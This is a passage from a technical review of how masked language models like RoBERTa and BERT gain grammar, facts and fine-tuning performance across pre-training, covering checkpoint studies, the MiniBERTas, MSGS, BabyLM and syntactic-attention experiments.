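Two tasks, MNLI and QNLI, were still improving after that point. In QNLI, a model judges whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Chiang and colleagues infer that inference tasks benefit from longer pre-training when they have many labelled examples. The number of examples alone can't explain the difference, since QQP, in which a model judges whether two questions mean the same thing, has 363,000 examples and had levelled off.

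Small late gains are also easier to detect on large development sets. The MNLI development set has almost 20,000 items, while the one for RTE, another inference task, has fewer than 300. A late gain of one point on RTE would be about three more correct answers, which could easily be due to chance.

The early scores on three of the smaller tasks, RTE, MRPC and STS-B (rating how similar two sentences are), have another explanation. The team fine-tuned ALBERT on MNLI before fine-tuning it on each of these tasks, so the scores include what the model learned from MNLI's 393,000 labels and do not measure the effect of pre-training alone.

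The team found similar curves for BERT and ELECTRA, a model trained to detect which words in a text another network has replaced. Both models' GLUE scores rose steeply in the first 100,000 updates and slowly after that. ALBERT's scores levelled off earliest, perhaps because its layers share parameters. The similarity across training objectives suggests the early rise is not peculiar to ALBERT, though all three models learned from the same labelled examples.

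### What the labelled examples add

A checkpoint's score can depend heavily on the number of labelled examples used to fine-tune it. *MaBERT* (2026) reports scores, averaged over five seeds, for a BERT model fine-tuned after 10% of its pre-training. The model scored 87.4% on SST-2 and 78.0% on MNLI, but only 57.8% on RTE. MNLI and RTE both test inference, and guessing gives a third on MNLI and about half on RTE. The low RTE score may be due to the small training set of 2,400 examples, though RTE's texts also differ from MNLI's. A researcher looking only at RTE would conclude that this checkpoint had learned little about inference, despite its much better result on MNLI.

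In *Amuro and Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) compared checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a left-to-right model with a billion parameters, before and after fine-tuning on 6,000 labelled examples per dataset. Before fine-tuning, they tested the checkpoints with four solved examples in the input, and accuracy on MNLI stayed flat throughout pre-training. But when they fine-tuned the checkpoints on MNLI, later ones scored higher, until about update 424,000.

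Pre-training had therefore better prepared the model for the task, though the untuned scores did not reflect this. The labelled examples presumably taught it how to give its answers, and perhaps part of the task too.

By contrast, OLMo-1B improved through pre-training alone on HellaSwag, a test of predicting how a short scene continues. Fine-tuning on general instructions did not raise its score further, even at early checkpoints. Sun and Dredze suggest that some tasks are close enough to ordinary text for a model to learn them without labels. Their checkpoint results come from one small model, and they did not measure how much scores vary between fine-tuning runs.

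A model can also learn shortcuts from a dataset. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reported that a simple text classifier got about 53% of MNLI right without seeing the first sentence. The people who wrote the second sentences had left clues in their wording, such as the negations they often used to write contradictions. An early checkpoint could learn such clues during fine-tuning and score well above chance without comparing the two sentences.

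Testing a fine-tuned model on another dataset for the same task can show whether it learned something more general. When Sun and Dredze fine-tuned OLMo-1B on MNLI, the model also improved on two other inference datasets, so it had learned more than the quirks of MNLI. Fine-tuning on PAWS, a paraphrase dataset, made it worse on other tests of paraphrase and similarity. Liu and colleagues and Chiang and colleagues tested each model on the dataset they had used for fine-tuning, so their timelines can't distinguish gains that carry over to other datasets from gains that don't.

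Fine-tuning a network with random parameters on the same labels would be another useful control. The difference between its score and a checkpoint's would show how much pre-training contributed.

### Where scores level off

A flat curve can mean that the model has stopped improving, that scores are already near the benchmark's maximum, or that fine-tuning makes up for what earlier checkpoints lack. In *UltraBERT*, Park, Lee and Kang (2026) ran the longest test with masked models, training models with 150 million and 1.3 billion parameters on 8.8 trillion tokens, nearly 70 times as many as the RoBERTa run processed. Scores on GLUE and on SQuAD 2.0, which includes some unanswerable questions, levelled off at about 1 to 2 trillion tokens, but the loss on hidden words kept falling.

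This plateau is unlikely to come from poor fine-tuning settings, because the team searched for good ones for each model and task. They also lowered the learning rate to zero before testing each checkpoint, so the checkpoints were comparable in that respect. For small tasks with less stable results, including CoLA, they took the median over four seeds.

Higher GLUE scores were also still possible. In a related experiment, Park and colleagues hid 15% of the tokens and trained each model until its scores levelled off. The 150-million-parameter model reached 88.9 on GLUE, and the 1.3-billion-parameter model reached 91.8. Hiding 6% of the tokens raised the smaller model's score to 89.5, while hiding 50% lowered it to 87.5. The level at which scores plateaued thus depended on the model's size and the share of tokens hidden in training.

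The team also compared their larger masked model with SmolLM2, a left-to-right model with 1.7 billion parameters, on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Given five solved examples, both models improved as pre-training went on. When checkpoints were fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions, the masked model's scores levelled off in later checkpoints while SmolLM2's kept rising. This may be because the masked model's late gains with five examples lay mainly in handling the format, which fine-tuning could also teach earlier checkpoints. The two models were also trained on different data, so the contrast may not be due to masking alone.

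In French models, scores on the same task can level off early in one model and late in another. *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?* (Antoun, Sagot and Seddah, 2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of a RoBERTa-type model, two versions of the newer ModernBERT, and a model based on DeBERTaV3, which learns to detect replaced words as ELECTRA does. Question-answering scores rose gradually throughout pre-training in all four models. Scores on recognizing names levelled off early, except in the DeBERTaV3-type model, which kept improving.

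On names, the DeBERTaV3-type model finished at 93.4, compared with 92.0 for the RoBERTa-type model trained on the same text. The other models' early plateau was therefore probably below the highest possible score on the test, though results varied by up to one point between seeds.

These results may not conflict with the BERT probes, which were still getting better at recognizing names late in training. The five BERT runs each processed only about 27 billion tokens, while the French models trained on hundreds of billions, so an "early" plateau in the French runs could come after more text than a BERT run processed in total.

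Antoun and colleagues also trained a ModernBERT on more carefully filtered text. This model plateaued sooner, but its final scores were only marginally higher on some tasks. They suggest that the standard French benchmarks may no longer separate good models from better ones, or that extra data brings diminishing returns to models of this kind.

### The late fall on MNLI and harm from longer pre-training

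In the RoBERTa run, accuracy on MNLI fell towards the end of pre-training. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that longer pre-training does not always improve fine-tuned performance. ALBERT was still improving on MNLI at that stage, so the fall does not occur in every model.

Later work found such harm at a larger scale in left-to-right models. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, fine-tuned OLMo-1B checkpoints to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pre-trained on 2.3 trillion, but afterwards it did up to 3% worse on a test of instruction-following and about 2% worse on ARC, a set of school science questions. The team had chosen the best learning rate for each checkpoint. Models with 7 billion parameters showed no such loss up to 3 trillion tokens.

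Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining and attribute it to models becoming more sensitive to parameter changes as pre-training continues. When they added the same amount of random noise to the parameters of different checkpoints, the later ones lost more of their ability to predict text. Fine-tuning also changes the parameters, so it can do more damage to a later checkpoint. Up to a point, the benefit of further pre-training outweighs this damage.

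They illustrate the trade-off with a simple linear network that learns a set of features one by one, from the strongest to the weakest. If *σ*ₙ is the strength of the *n*-th feature, learning it lowers the loss by *σ*ₙ². But it also gives the noise another way to do harm. With noise of variance *γ*² and *d* dimensions, the change in the loss of the noisy network is

$$\tilde{L}_n - \tilde{L}_{n-1} \ge (2d\gamma^2 - \sigma_n)\,\sigma_n$$

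Once *σ*ₙ is smaller than 2*dγ*², learning another feature makes the noisy network worse. More noise moves this point earlier. In experiments with small language models, a higher fine-tuning learning rate had the same effect.

Fixed settings could therefore explain RoBERTa's drop on MNLI, since a learning rate that suited the middle checkpoints may have been too high for the last ones. Springer and colleagues found that using the same high rate for every checkpoint often made later checkpoints perform worse, even on the task they were fine-tuned for. On RTE, later checkpoints did worse even when the rate was tuned.

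The comparison is limited because these models were left-to-right, unlike RoBERTa, and most were trained on more tokens per parameter. OLMo-1B's results after fine-tuning began to worsen beyond about 2,500 tokens per parameter, while the RoBERTa run ended at roughly 1,000.

The learning rate during pre-training may matter as well as the amount of text. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, measured how much a model's predictions changed when they added noise to its parameters. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, this sensitivity stayed flat while the pre-training learning rate was constant and rose sharply when the rate fell. The loss of general abilities after fine-tuning jumped at the same time. Rofin and colleagues note that this evidence is correlational, and they did not measure test performance on the fine-tuned task,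 which is what fell in RoBERTa.

Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and either lowered the learning rate after warm-up or kept it constant. The constant-rate models scored 1.7 and 0.8 points below the best models with a falling rate before fine-tuning, but 0.3 and 1.1 points above them afterwards.

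RoBERTa's learning rate fell for almost the whole run, so its last checkpoints had both the most training and the lowest rate. Their fine-tuned scores cannot show which of the two mattered.

Long pre-training does not have to harm a masked model. Park and colleagues' smaller model processed almost 59,000 tokens per parameter, and its GLUE scores levelled off instead of collapsing. They tuned the fine-tuning settings, which supports the idea that fixed settings caused RoBERTa's collapse. Random variation between fine-tuning runs could also explain it, since Liu and colleagues do not report results for several seeds. Fine-tuning the last few RoBERTa checkpoints on MNLI with several learning rates and seeds would distinguish these explanations.

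## RoBERTa models trained on different amounts of text

Researchers can also train separate models to completion on different amounts of text and compare the results, rather than following checkpoints through a single run. RoBERTa models need only 10 to 100 million words to learn most of the grammar in these tests, but billions to learn many facts and do well on SuperGLUE. A model trained on a million words can already encode some grammatical features, but models mostly base new decisions on simpler cues until they have been trained on billions of words.

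### Finished models compared with checkpoints

An early checkpoint from a run on a large corpus has been trained on each passage at most once, and its learning rate is still high. A finished model from a small corpus has been trained on the same passages many times. Checkpoints therefore show how early in a run a score rises, while finished models show how much distinct text is enough to raise it.

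A model can process hundreds of times more text than its training set contains, by repeating the same text. Learning grammar apparently takes many updates but not much distinct text. In the RoBERTa run by Liu and colleagues, one pass through 100 million words would take about 900 updates, less than a tenth of the learning-rate warm-up. That model reached its 97% mark for linguistic labels only after about 26 billion tokens. Yet Zhang and colleagues found that finished models had learned most such information from 100 million words. The best of those models may have processed as many as 16 billion tokens over its repeated passes.

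### The MiniBERTas

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained and released the MiniBERTas, the twelve models used in this work. They trained three models on each of four amounts of text: 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. About three quarters of the text came from Wikipedia and the rest from Smashwords, a site for self-published e-books.

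The team trained 25 models with different settings on each of the three smaller amounts of text, and 10 on the largest. From each group, they kept three models of the same size with the lowest perplexity on held-out text. They compared these with Facebook's RoBERTa-base, which they estimate was trained on about 30 billion words.

The table describes the best model in each group. The perplexities come from *The MiniBERTas* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2020). The last two columns are estimates that assume full-length sequences and 1.2 tokens per word. For the MiniBERTas, these estimates are upper limits, because training stopped early if perplexity no longer improved.

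| Words of text | Parameters | Perplexity | Tokens processed | Passes through the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 45 million | 134.18 | 2.6 billion | 2,200 |
| 10 million | 125 million | 10.78 | 2.6 billion | 220 |
| 100 million | 125 million | 4.61 | 16 billion | 140 |
| 1 billion | 125 million | 3.84 | 65 billion | 54 |
| 30 billion (RoBERTa-base) | 125 million | 3.41 | 2,000 billion | 57 |

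Models in the same group also differ in batch size and number of updates. The weakest billion-word model has a perplexity of 4.25, which is closer to that of the best 100-million-word model than to that of the best billion-word model.

### Putting the tests on one scale

Zhang and colleagues tested these models, along with three untrained ones, on edge probing, BLiMP, LAMA and five SuperGLUE tasks. They also measured codelength on the edge-probing tasks. To each set of results they fitted a curve that rises and then levels off:

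$$E(P_n) = P_\infty - (P_\infty - P_0)\,e^{-\alpha n^{\beta}}$$

Here *n* is the number of words of training text, *P*₀ is the score without pre-training, and *P*∞ is the score that the curve approaches with unlimited text. The coefficients α and β determine where the rise comes and how steep it is. For most tests, the team then rescaled the scores so that *P*₀ became 0 and *P*∞ became 1. The curve has made 90% of its gains when the exponential term has shrunk to 0.1, which happens at

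$$n_{90} = \left(\frac{\ln 10}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If β were 0.5, for example, going from 50% to 90% of the gains would take 11 times as much text.

This scale removes the head start that the checkpoint study's relative thresholds give to tests where guessing scores well. If BLiMP accuracy rises from 50% to 80%, for example, the 90% mark is now 77%, because the model has to cover 90% of the distance from guessing to its best score, as on any other test. Grammar still comes before facts on this scale, so the head start cannot fully explain that order.

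The curves are less reliable between and beyond the amounts tested. No model was trained on between 10 and 100 million words, so any estimate in that range is an interpolation. Where scores are still rising at 30 billion words, *P*∞ is an extrapolation, and so is any percentage of the total gain.

In their 2020 preprint, Zhang and colleagues used a different curve and scaled the scores so that the worst score of any model was 0 and the best was 1. The published 2021 version had the same estimates for the probes and added LAMA.

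### Grammar before facts and SuperGLUE

| Test | Where the gains come |
|---|---|
| Syntactic probes | 90% by about 10 million words |
| Semantic probes | mostly before 100 million, with a slight rise after |
| BLiMP | mostly between 1 and 100 million |
| LAMA | on most tasks, fastest after 100 million |
| Winograd coreference probe | only between 1 and 30 billion |
| SuperGLUE | on most tasks, fastest after 1 billion |

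The **syntactic probes** cover parts of speech, phrases and grammatical dependencies. In an early test by Zhang and colleagues, a model trained on a million words came closer to RoBERTa-base on a syntactic task than on a semantic one. It scored 7.1 F1 points below RoBERTa-base at labelling dependencies and 24.3 points below at identifying how two nouns in a sentence are related, for instance as cause and effect.

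The late rise on the **Winograd probe**, which uses pronouns that take commonsense to resolve, is weaker evidence than it appears. In the published version, Zhang and colleagues caution that the probe's dataset is smaller than the others and that results on Winograd tasks depend heavily on how researchers set them up. The evidence also comes from a single model, RoBERTa-base.

*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* reports **BLiMP** scores of 59%, 73% and 80% for the MiniBERTas trained on 1, 10 and 100 million words. The 100-million-word models come within 9 points of individual human judgments, and RoBERTa-base, trained on 300 times as much text, gains only 6 points more. But the *retrospective analysis* suggests that the human judges' majority vote, which was right 96% of the time, may be a fairer standard, and the 100-million-word models fall 16 points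 short of it.

Results again vary widely around the average, depending on the grammatical phenomenon. Long-distance dependencies, such as the link between "which bikes" and the verb in "Which bikes is John fixing?", take more text to learn than agreement does, perhaps because they are rarer and span more words. No model, including RoBERTa-base, learns the quantifier sets well. One pair in these sets contrasts the acceptable "Nobody ate more than two cookies" with the unacceptable "Nobody ate at least two cookies."

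Other researchers also found that extra text brings limited gains in grammar. Zhang and colleagues cite Hu and colleagues (2020), who found that a GPT-2 trained on 42 million words did about as well on a syntax benchmark as a similar model trained on 100 times as much text. Pérez-Mayos (2021) concluded in *How much pretraining data do language models need to learn syntax?* that models trained on more text encode more syntax overall but do not always do better on individual syntactic phenomena.

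LAMA scores partly reflect which facts the training text contains. The 100-million-word corpus included about 75 million words from Wikipedia, only around 3% of the English Wikipedia at the time. Facts in ConceptNet, LAMA's commonsense set, depend less on whether the training text includes a particular article. Yet ConceptNet scores also rose by more than five percentage points between 1 and 30 billion words, a large gain given that every model scored below about 20%.

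On SuperGLUE, scores on only one of the five tasks showed any sign of levelling off at 30 billion words. Zhang and colleagues expected 10 to 100 times as much text to bring further large gains.

**Codelength**, the number of bits needed to transmit a task's labels and the probe, improved on nearly the same schedule as probe accuracy, with most of the reduction coming before 100 million words. Zhang and colleagues had expected codelength to improve later, as features became easier to extract. They note in their preprint that the total mostly tracked the probe's error, which would hide such a change. The part of the codelength that describes the probe shrank on many tasks as the amount of text grew. In the preprint, they suggested that features might be becoming more accessible, but in the published version they say only that the effect was small and inconsistent.

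Grammatical knowledge levels off so early that something else must cause the late gains on SuperGLUE. Zhang and colleagues think factual knowledge is a likely cause. They also suggest that a model may encode grammatical features long before it uses them in fine-tuning. Warstadt and colleagues had trained the MiniBERTas to investigate this possibility.

### A training set that fits two rules

Labelled examples often fit more than one rule, which is how negations became a shortcut for spotting contradictions in MNLI. Warstadt and colleagues' Mixed Signals Generalization Set (MSGS) creates this ambiguity on purpose. Each of its 20 tasks pairs a linguistic feature with a surface cue that indicates the same label for every training sentence but a different label for every test sentence.

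The invented sentences below follow one of the tasks. The linguistic feature is whether the main verb is in the "-ing" form, and the surface cue is whether the sentence contains "the".

| Use | Sentence | Main verb in "-ing" | Contains "the" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The boy who sings is waving. | yes | yes | 1 |
| Training | A boy who is singing waves. | no | no | 0 |
| Test | Some girls who read are smiling. | yes | no | 1 |
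| Test | The girls who are reading smile. | no | yes | 0 |

Both rules fit the training sentences perfectly. On the test sentences, a model that has learned to check the main verb gets both labels right, and a model that looks for "the" gets both wrong. Each sentence contains one "-ing" verb, so the model has to work out which verb is the main one rather than just notice the ending.

Warstadt and colleagues summarize the test results in a linguistic bias score, which is the Matthews correlation between the model's answers and the labels:

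$$\text{LBS} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

*TP* and *TN* are the numbers of sentences that the model correctly labels 1 and 0, while *FP* and *FN* are the numbers that it wrongly labels 1 and 0. If there are 50 test sentences with each label and the model gets 40 of each right, the score is (40 × 40 − 10 × 10) / 2,500, or 0.6. A model that always follows the linguistic feature scores 1, and one that always follows the surface cue scores −1. A score near 0 can mean that the model mixes the two rules or that it is guessing.

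The other linguistic features are whether a sentence contains an irregular past-tense verb, whether it contains an adjective, and whether it contains the control construction. "Sue is eager to sleep" has the control construction but "Sue is likely to sleep" does not, because being eager is a property of Sue and being likely is not. The other surface cues are the sentence's length, whether it starts with "the", whether "the" comes before "a", and whether the sentence is in title case. The test sentences come from different templates than the training sentences, and tasks that depend on particular words use different words in the test, so a model cannot succeed by memorizing keywords or sentence patterns.

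### Encoding a feature and preferring it

A preference between two features is only meaningful if the model can detect both. Warstadt and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned each model on control tasks, which required it to recognize a single feature with no competing cue. Most models were nearly perfect on most features, but those trained on less than 100 million words did poorly on two, adjectives and the syntactic construction called control. The team excluded a model's results on an ambiguous task if it had scored below 0.7 on the control task for either feature.

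On the ambiguous tasks, all the MiniBERTas relied more on surface cues overall. Only RoBERTa-base regularly used the linguistic feature, and it still followed the surface cue much of the time. When the cue was the presence of "the", only RoBERTa-base usually relied on the linguistic feature, even though the cue predicted every training label.

The team then measured how much evidence it took to switch a model to the linguistic rule. In these inoculation experiments, they replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with ones that fit only that rule.

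| Words of pre-training text | Share of such sentences at which the linguistic rule takes over |
|---|---|
| 1 million | not fully, even at 1% |
| 10 million and 100 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| 30 billion | already partly at 0% |

On the task that pairs irregular verbs with title case, RoBERTa-base needed only 10 such sentences among 10,000, while the models trained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100. The inoculation results make the trend more convincing because they show differences between models that all rely on the surface cue when the training set is fully ambiguous.

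The models' preferences also depended on the surface cue. Most models favoured the linguistic feature over sentence length without any inoculation, but they strongly favoured title case over the linguistic feature. So there is no single amount of text at which a model starts to prefer linguistic features.

The gap between encoding a feature and preferring it probably looks more general than it is, because Warstadt and colleagues left out several linguistic features that their models did not encode. One was whether a sentence contains a pair of antonyms, such as "little" and "big", which only RoBERTa-base could learn to recognize. Models encode most of the remaining features early, and the gap might be much shorter for a feature they encode only at 30 billion words.

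The control tasks also use a looser standard for "encoding" than a probe on a frozen model does. Fine-tuning changes the whole network, so success shows that the model can learn the feature from thousands of labelled sentences, though the feature may have been hard to read from the model beforehand.

### Why a feature can have two dates

The two dates can be far apart, as they are for the position of the main verb. Models could learn to recognize this feature after pre-training on only a million words. But when they could rely on either the verb's position or the word "the", only RoBERTa-base usually preferred the verb's position without help, which puts the later date somewhere between 1 billion and 30 billion words. A timeline from a probe would show only the early date.

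In the RoBERTa run by Liu and colleagues, probe scores for linguistic labels level off within the first 20% of training. This shows when a classifier can extract the labels, but during the other 80% the model may still be learning to rely on those features when the labelled examples fit more than one feature. Fine-tuned scores depend both on whether the model has learned the features and on whether it relies on them, so they could keep rising after the probe scores level off, even if the model gained no new facts or commonsense.

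BLiMP fits neither date exactly. A model gets a pair right only if its word predictions reflect the grammar, so it is using the grammar in some sense. But BLiMP scores improve mainly before 100 million words of training text, when the same models still choose surface cues on MSGS. So a model can use agreement to predict a word without treating grammar as the likely basis for a new task.

None of these studies ran MSGS on checkpoints from a single RoBERTa training run. Doing so would show whether the preference appears gradually during training or depends on billions of words of distinct text.

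### What else changes with the amount of text

The models trained on a million words have 45 million parameters, and all the others have 125 million, so the large gain between 1 and 10 million words could come partly from model size. But the smaller models were the best the search found for so little text, so a larger network would not necessarily have helped.

RoBERTa-base had 30 times as much training text as the billion-word models, but it also processed about 30 times as many tokens in total as the best of them. The late gains on SuperGLUE and MSGS could therefore come from more text or from longer training. Results from T5, Google's encoder-decoder model, suggest that training length matters. Zhang and colleagues report that Raffel and colleagues (2020) trained T5 models on 34 billion tokens each, repeating the text where necessary. Models with about 500 million distinct tokens did about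 as well on SuperGLUE and similar tasks as models with 34 billion.

The comparison with T5 is inexact because T5 has about twice as many parameters as RoBERTa-base and receives its tasks in a different format, but it still weakens the conclusion that SuperGLUE requires billions of words of distinct text. Micheli and colleagues (2020) likewise found that a French model trained on 100 megabytes of text did about as well at question answering as models trained on up to 4 gigabytes. Liu and colleagues saw little benefit from tripling the amount of Wikipedia text while keeping the number of updates fixed.

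Unlike the MiniBERTas, RoBERTa-base was also trained on news, web pages and stories, which could have helped it with common sense in particular.

These problems matter less for grammar than for the other abilities. Much of the gain in grammar comes between 10 and 100 million words, where model size and the mix of sources stay the same. However, the best 100-million-word model may have processed up to six times as many tokens. The claims about abilities that need billions of words depend on the step from 1 to 30 billion, where the amount of text, the training length and the sources all change. Training RoBERTa on 1 billion and 30 billion words from the same sources, with the same number of updates, would show how much of the gain comes from the additional text.

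### Recent results from BabyLM

Since 2023, the annual BabyLM Challenge has tested how well models learn from about as much language as a child encounters. Entrants train on up to 10 million words in one track and 100 million in another. The table compares some BLiMP scores collected in the *retrospective analysis*.

| Model | Type | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniBERTas, 2020 | masked | 73% | 80% |
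| ELC-BERT, a 2023 winner | masked | 80% | 85% |
| GPT-2, a 2025 baseline | left-to-right | 66% | 75% |
| Winners for accuracy, 2025 | masked | 71% | 77% |

ELC-BERT matched the BLiMP scores of the 100-million-word MiniBERTas after training on a tenth of the text, so the amount of text needed for a given score depends on the model's design. GPT-BERT, which won the 2024 BabyLM Challenge, combines masked and left-to-right training. It scored 86% with 100 million words, about the same as RoBERTa-base, which was trained on 300 times as much text.

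The lower scores of the 2025 winners may reflect a new rule. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the organizers now limit training to the equivalent of ten passes through the full allowance of text. More passes had improved results the year before, which favoured teams with more computing power, and the organizers consider dozens or hundreds of repetitions unrealistic for a child. By the organizers' count, the MiniBERTas would have been far over the limit. The 2025 winners also differ in architecture from earlier ones, so the table does not show how much the limit affected their scores.

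Entrants in 2025 also had to submit checkpoints, starting with one for every million words up to 10 million. Every model's BLiMP score rose as it processed more words. Scores on EWoK, a test of world knowledge and common sense, generally improved too but stayed below 60%, only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. Another test compared the past tenses that models and people prefer for invented verbs, such as "veeded" or "vode" for "veed". Models made no progress on it for the first 10 to 50 million words and then began to improve.

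Some models in the 100-million-word track scored about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, but scored lower on GLUE. As in the RoBERTa results, models can learn most of what BLiMP tests from little text, but training on much more text improves their scores on benchmarks that draw on other abilities.

Researchers disagree about how to describe the grammar these models learn. Wilcox (2025) concludes from the first challenge that models can learn robust linguistic generalizations from a human-sized amount of text, though not yet the way people do. The *retrospective analysis* emphasizes the failures. On PoSH-Bench, which tests constructions central to debates about how children learn syntax, a GPT-2 trained on 10 million words scored 65%, and one trained on 50 million scored only 69%. Performance on forming questions was barely above chance. High BLiMP averages fit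 both views because they can hide near-total failure on rarer constructions.

Child-directed language did not give the models a consistent advantage. A GPT-2 model trained on 4.3 million words of conversations with children scored 61% on BLiMP, the same as one trained on an equal amount of Wikipedia text. On PoSH-Bench, however, training on a mixture that included child-directed speech worked better than training on Wikipedia. The source of the text may therefore matter more for some constructions than an overall BLiMP score indicates.

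The first BabyLM Challenge also included MSGS. ELC-BERT had a linguistic bias score of −0.01 after training on 10 million words and 0.10 after 100 million, while most other entries favoured surface cues. A well-designed masked model can therefore begin to prefer linguistic features with much less text than RoBERTa-base had, but the preference is very weak at 100 million words. Later challenges dropped MSGS, so GPT-BERT and the 2025 winners have no comparable scores from them.

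## Changes inside the network and experiments that block them

RoBERTa learns grammar before most commonsense knowledge, but this order does not show that it needs grammar to learn the later abilities, which might simply take more training. To find out, researchers have to prevent the early change and check whether the later one still happens, as Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) did with BERT in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*. Some of BERT's attention heads begin to follow grammatical relations shortly before its BLiMP score rises sharply, and the rise does not happen if training penalizes this kind of attention. The same experiments give little evidence that BERT must do well on BLiMP to do well on GLUE.

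### Attention heads that follow grammatical relations

Tokens in a transformer exchange information through attention heads. BERT-base has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers. For each token, a head divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens of the passage, and these weights determine how much information the token takes from each. Some heads specialize during training, although nobody assigns them a task. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model predicting "nests" is likely to rely on "builds", the verb it is the object of, and on "ugly", the adjective that describes it. One head may connect objects with their verbs, and another nouns with their adjectives. Chen and colleagues call this specialization syntactic attention structure.

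To score it, they compare the heads with a dependency parse, which gives each word a parent. The parent of "ugly" is "nests", and the parent of "nests" is "builds". A head's guess for the parent of word *i* is the word with the strongest attention link to it in either direction:

$$f_h(x_i) = \arg\max_{x_j}\,\max\left(\alpha^{h}_{ij},\, \alpha^{h}_{ji}\right)$$

where α*ᵢⱼ* is the weight that head *h* gives to word *j* when processing word *i*. For each type of relation, the team picks the head that guesses best. The unlabelled attachment score (UAS) is the share of words whose parent these heads find, measured on 1,000 documents from the *Wall Street Journal*. The score uses the known relation to choose the head, so it overstates how well attention alone could parse a sentence, but it can still show changes between checkpoints.

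### Two sudden changes in BERT

Chen and colleagues trained BERT-base with three seeds on Wikipedia and books. They planned a million updates but analysed only the first 300,000 because training became numerically unstable after that. In all three runs, the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 updates. UAS rose sharply at the start of this drop, then levelled off while the loss kept falling. BLiMP accuracy rose sharply a little later. They call the starts of these two rises the structure onset and the capabilities onset.

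They locate each onset with a formula that looks for the sharpest upward bend in a curve *f*:

$$\text{break}(f,\Delta) = \arg\max_t\,\big(\,[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)]-[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)]\,\big)$$

As an invented example, suppose UAS is 20% at 15,000 and 20,000 updates, 50% at 25,000, and 52% at 30,000. With Δ set to 5,000 updates, the bracketed difference is 30 − 0 = 30 at 20,000 updates and 2 − 30 = −28 at 25,000, so the onset is at 20,000. The formula gives an onset for any curve, even a smooth one, so having an onset doesn't show that the change was sudden.

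Accuracy can make gradual progress look sudden, because an answer counts as wrong until the model scores the right option above the wrong one. Chen and colleagues therefore also measured how much attention went to the right word and how strongly the model preferred the right sentence. Both measures still jumped. The jumps remained when the researchers plotted the curves against the distance the parameters had moved, so a burst of large updates does not explain them. The learning-rate warm-up had ended at 10,000 updates, well before the fall in loss.

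Fine-tuned scores on most GLUE tasks jumped at the structure onset, before BLiMP scores did. Fine-tuning on labelled examples may help a model use its new attention patterns before those patterns improve its word predictions. The public MultiBERTs runs also show a steep early rise in UAS, but their checkpoints start too late to show whether UAS rose before BLiMP scores.

### Training with syntactic attention blocked or rewarded

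To change the attention itself, the team added a term to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{MLM}} + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)} \gamma(x_i,x_j), \qquad \gamma(x_i,x_j) = \max_{h}\alpha^{h}_{ij} + \max_{h}\alpha^{h}_{ji}$$

The sum covers every pair of words that a parser has linked, and each maximum is over all heads in all layers. If the strongest weight from "ugly" to "nests" is 0.6 and the strongest weight back is 0.3, γ is 0.9. With λ at 0.001, the pair adds 0.0009 to the loss, so training tends to reduce these weights. A negative λ tends to increase them.

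The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 and 300,000 updates. GLUE and BLiMP are in per cent.

| Syntactic attention | Loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77, then 1.55 | 74, then 74 | 74, then 75 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39, then 2.17 | 59, then 63 | 74, then 77 |
| Penalized throughout | 2.02, then 1.76 | 69, then 73 | 67, then 62 |
| Penalized for the first 3,000 updates | 1.75, then 1.55 | 74, then 75 | 75, then 76 |

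With a permanent penalty, neither onset clearly appeared, and BLiMP accuracy stayed lower. Accuracy was still above the 50% expected from guessing, so the model had learned some grammar without the usual attention heads. Chen and colleagues conclude that handling complex grammar requires syntactic attention, though they accept that a model without it eventually develops other ways to represent some of the lost information.

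GLUE scores recovered much better than BLiMP scores. After 300,000 updates, the penalized model was 13 points behind the ordinary one on BLiMP but only one point behind on GLUE. If GLUE performance depended heavily on the grammar that BLiMP tests, the GLUE gap should have been larger. But fine-tuning may have hidden some of the damage by restoring some of the missing attention.

A permanent reward improved the loss early in training but made it much worse later, and it gave the lowest GLUE scores of all. BLiMP scores were no worse, so the extra attention to grammatical neighbours apparently harmed something other than grammar.

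The brief penalty gave a small, temporary benefit. UAS rose earlier and further once the penalty ended, and at 100,000 updates the loss was 0.02 lower than in ordinary training. That difference was statistically significant, but the differences on GLUE and BLiMP were not. By 300,000 updates the two losses were equal. The comparison at 100,000 updates is also biased towards the brief penalty, because the team tried several durations and chose 3,000 updates for its low loss at that point.

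Longer penalties did more harm. In the permanently penalized model, the loss dropped suddenly at about 6,000 updates, well before the drop in ordinary training. Chen and colleagues attribute this early drop to an alternative strategy that relies on more distant words. Around that time, the model began to fill blanks better when it had many surrounding words, and it improved with shorter contexts only later. It also gave less attention to nearby words than the ordinary model did.

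Models had the worst loss, GLUE and BLiMP results when the team lifted the penalty during this early drop. Lifting it well afterwards harmed the models less, but UAS never rose sharply as it usually does. The team concludes that the two strategies compete, and that models in ordinary training adopt syntactic attention early because it is simple.

### How strong the causal evidence is

The timing is the most convincing evidence that syntactic attention contributes to the BLiMP rise. When penalties of different lengths moved the structure onset, the capabilities onset still came after it. If the two onsets were close together only by chance, they would be less likely to move together.

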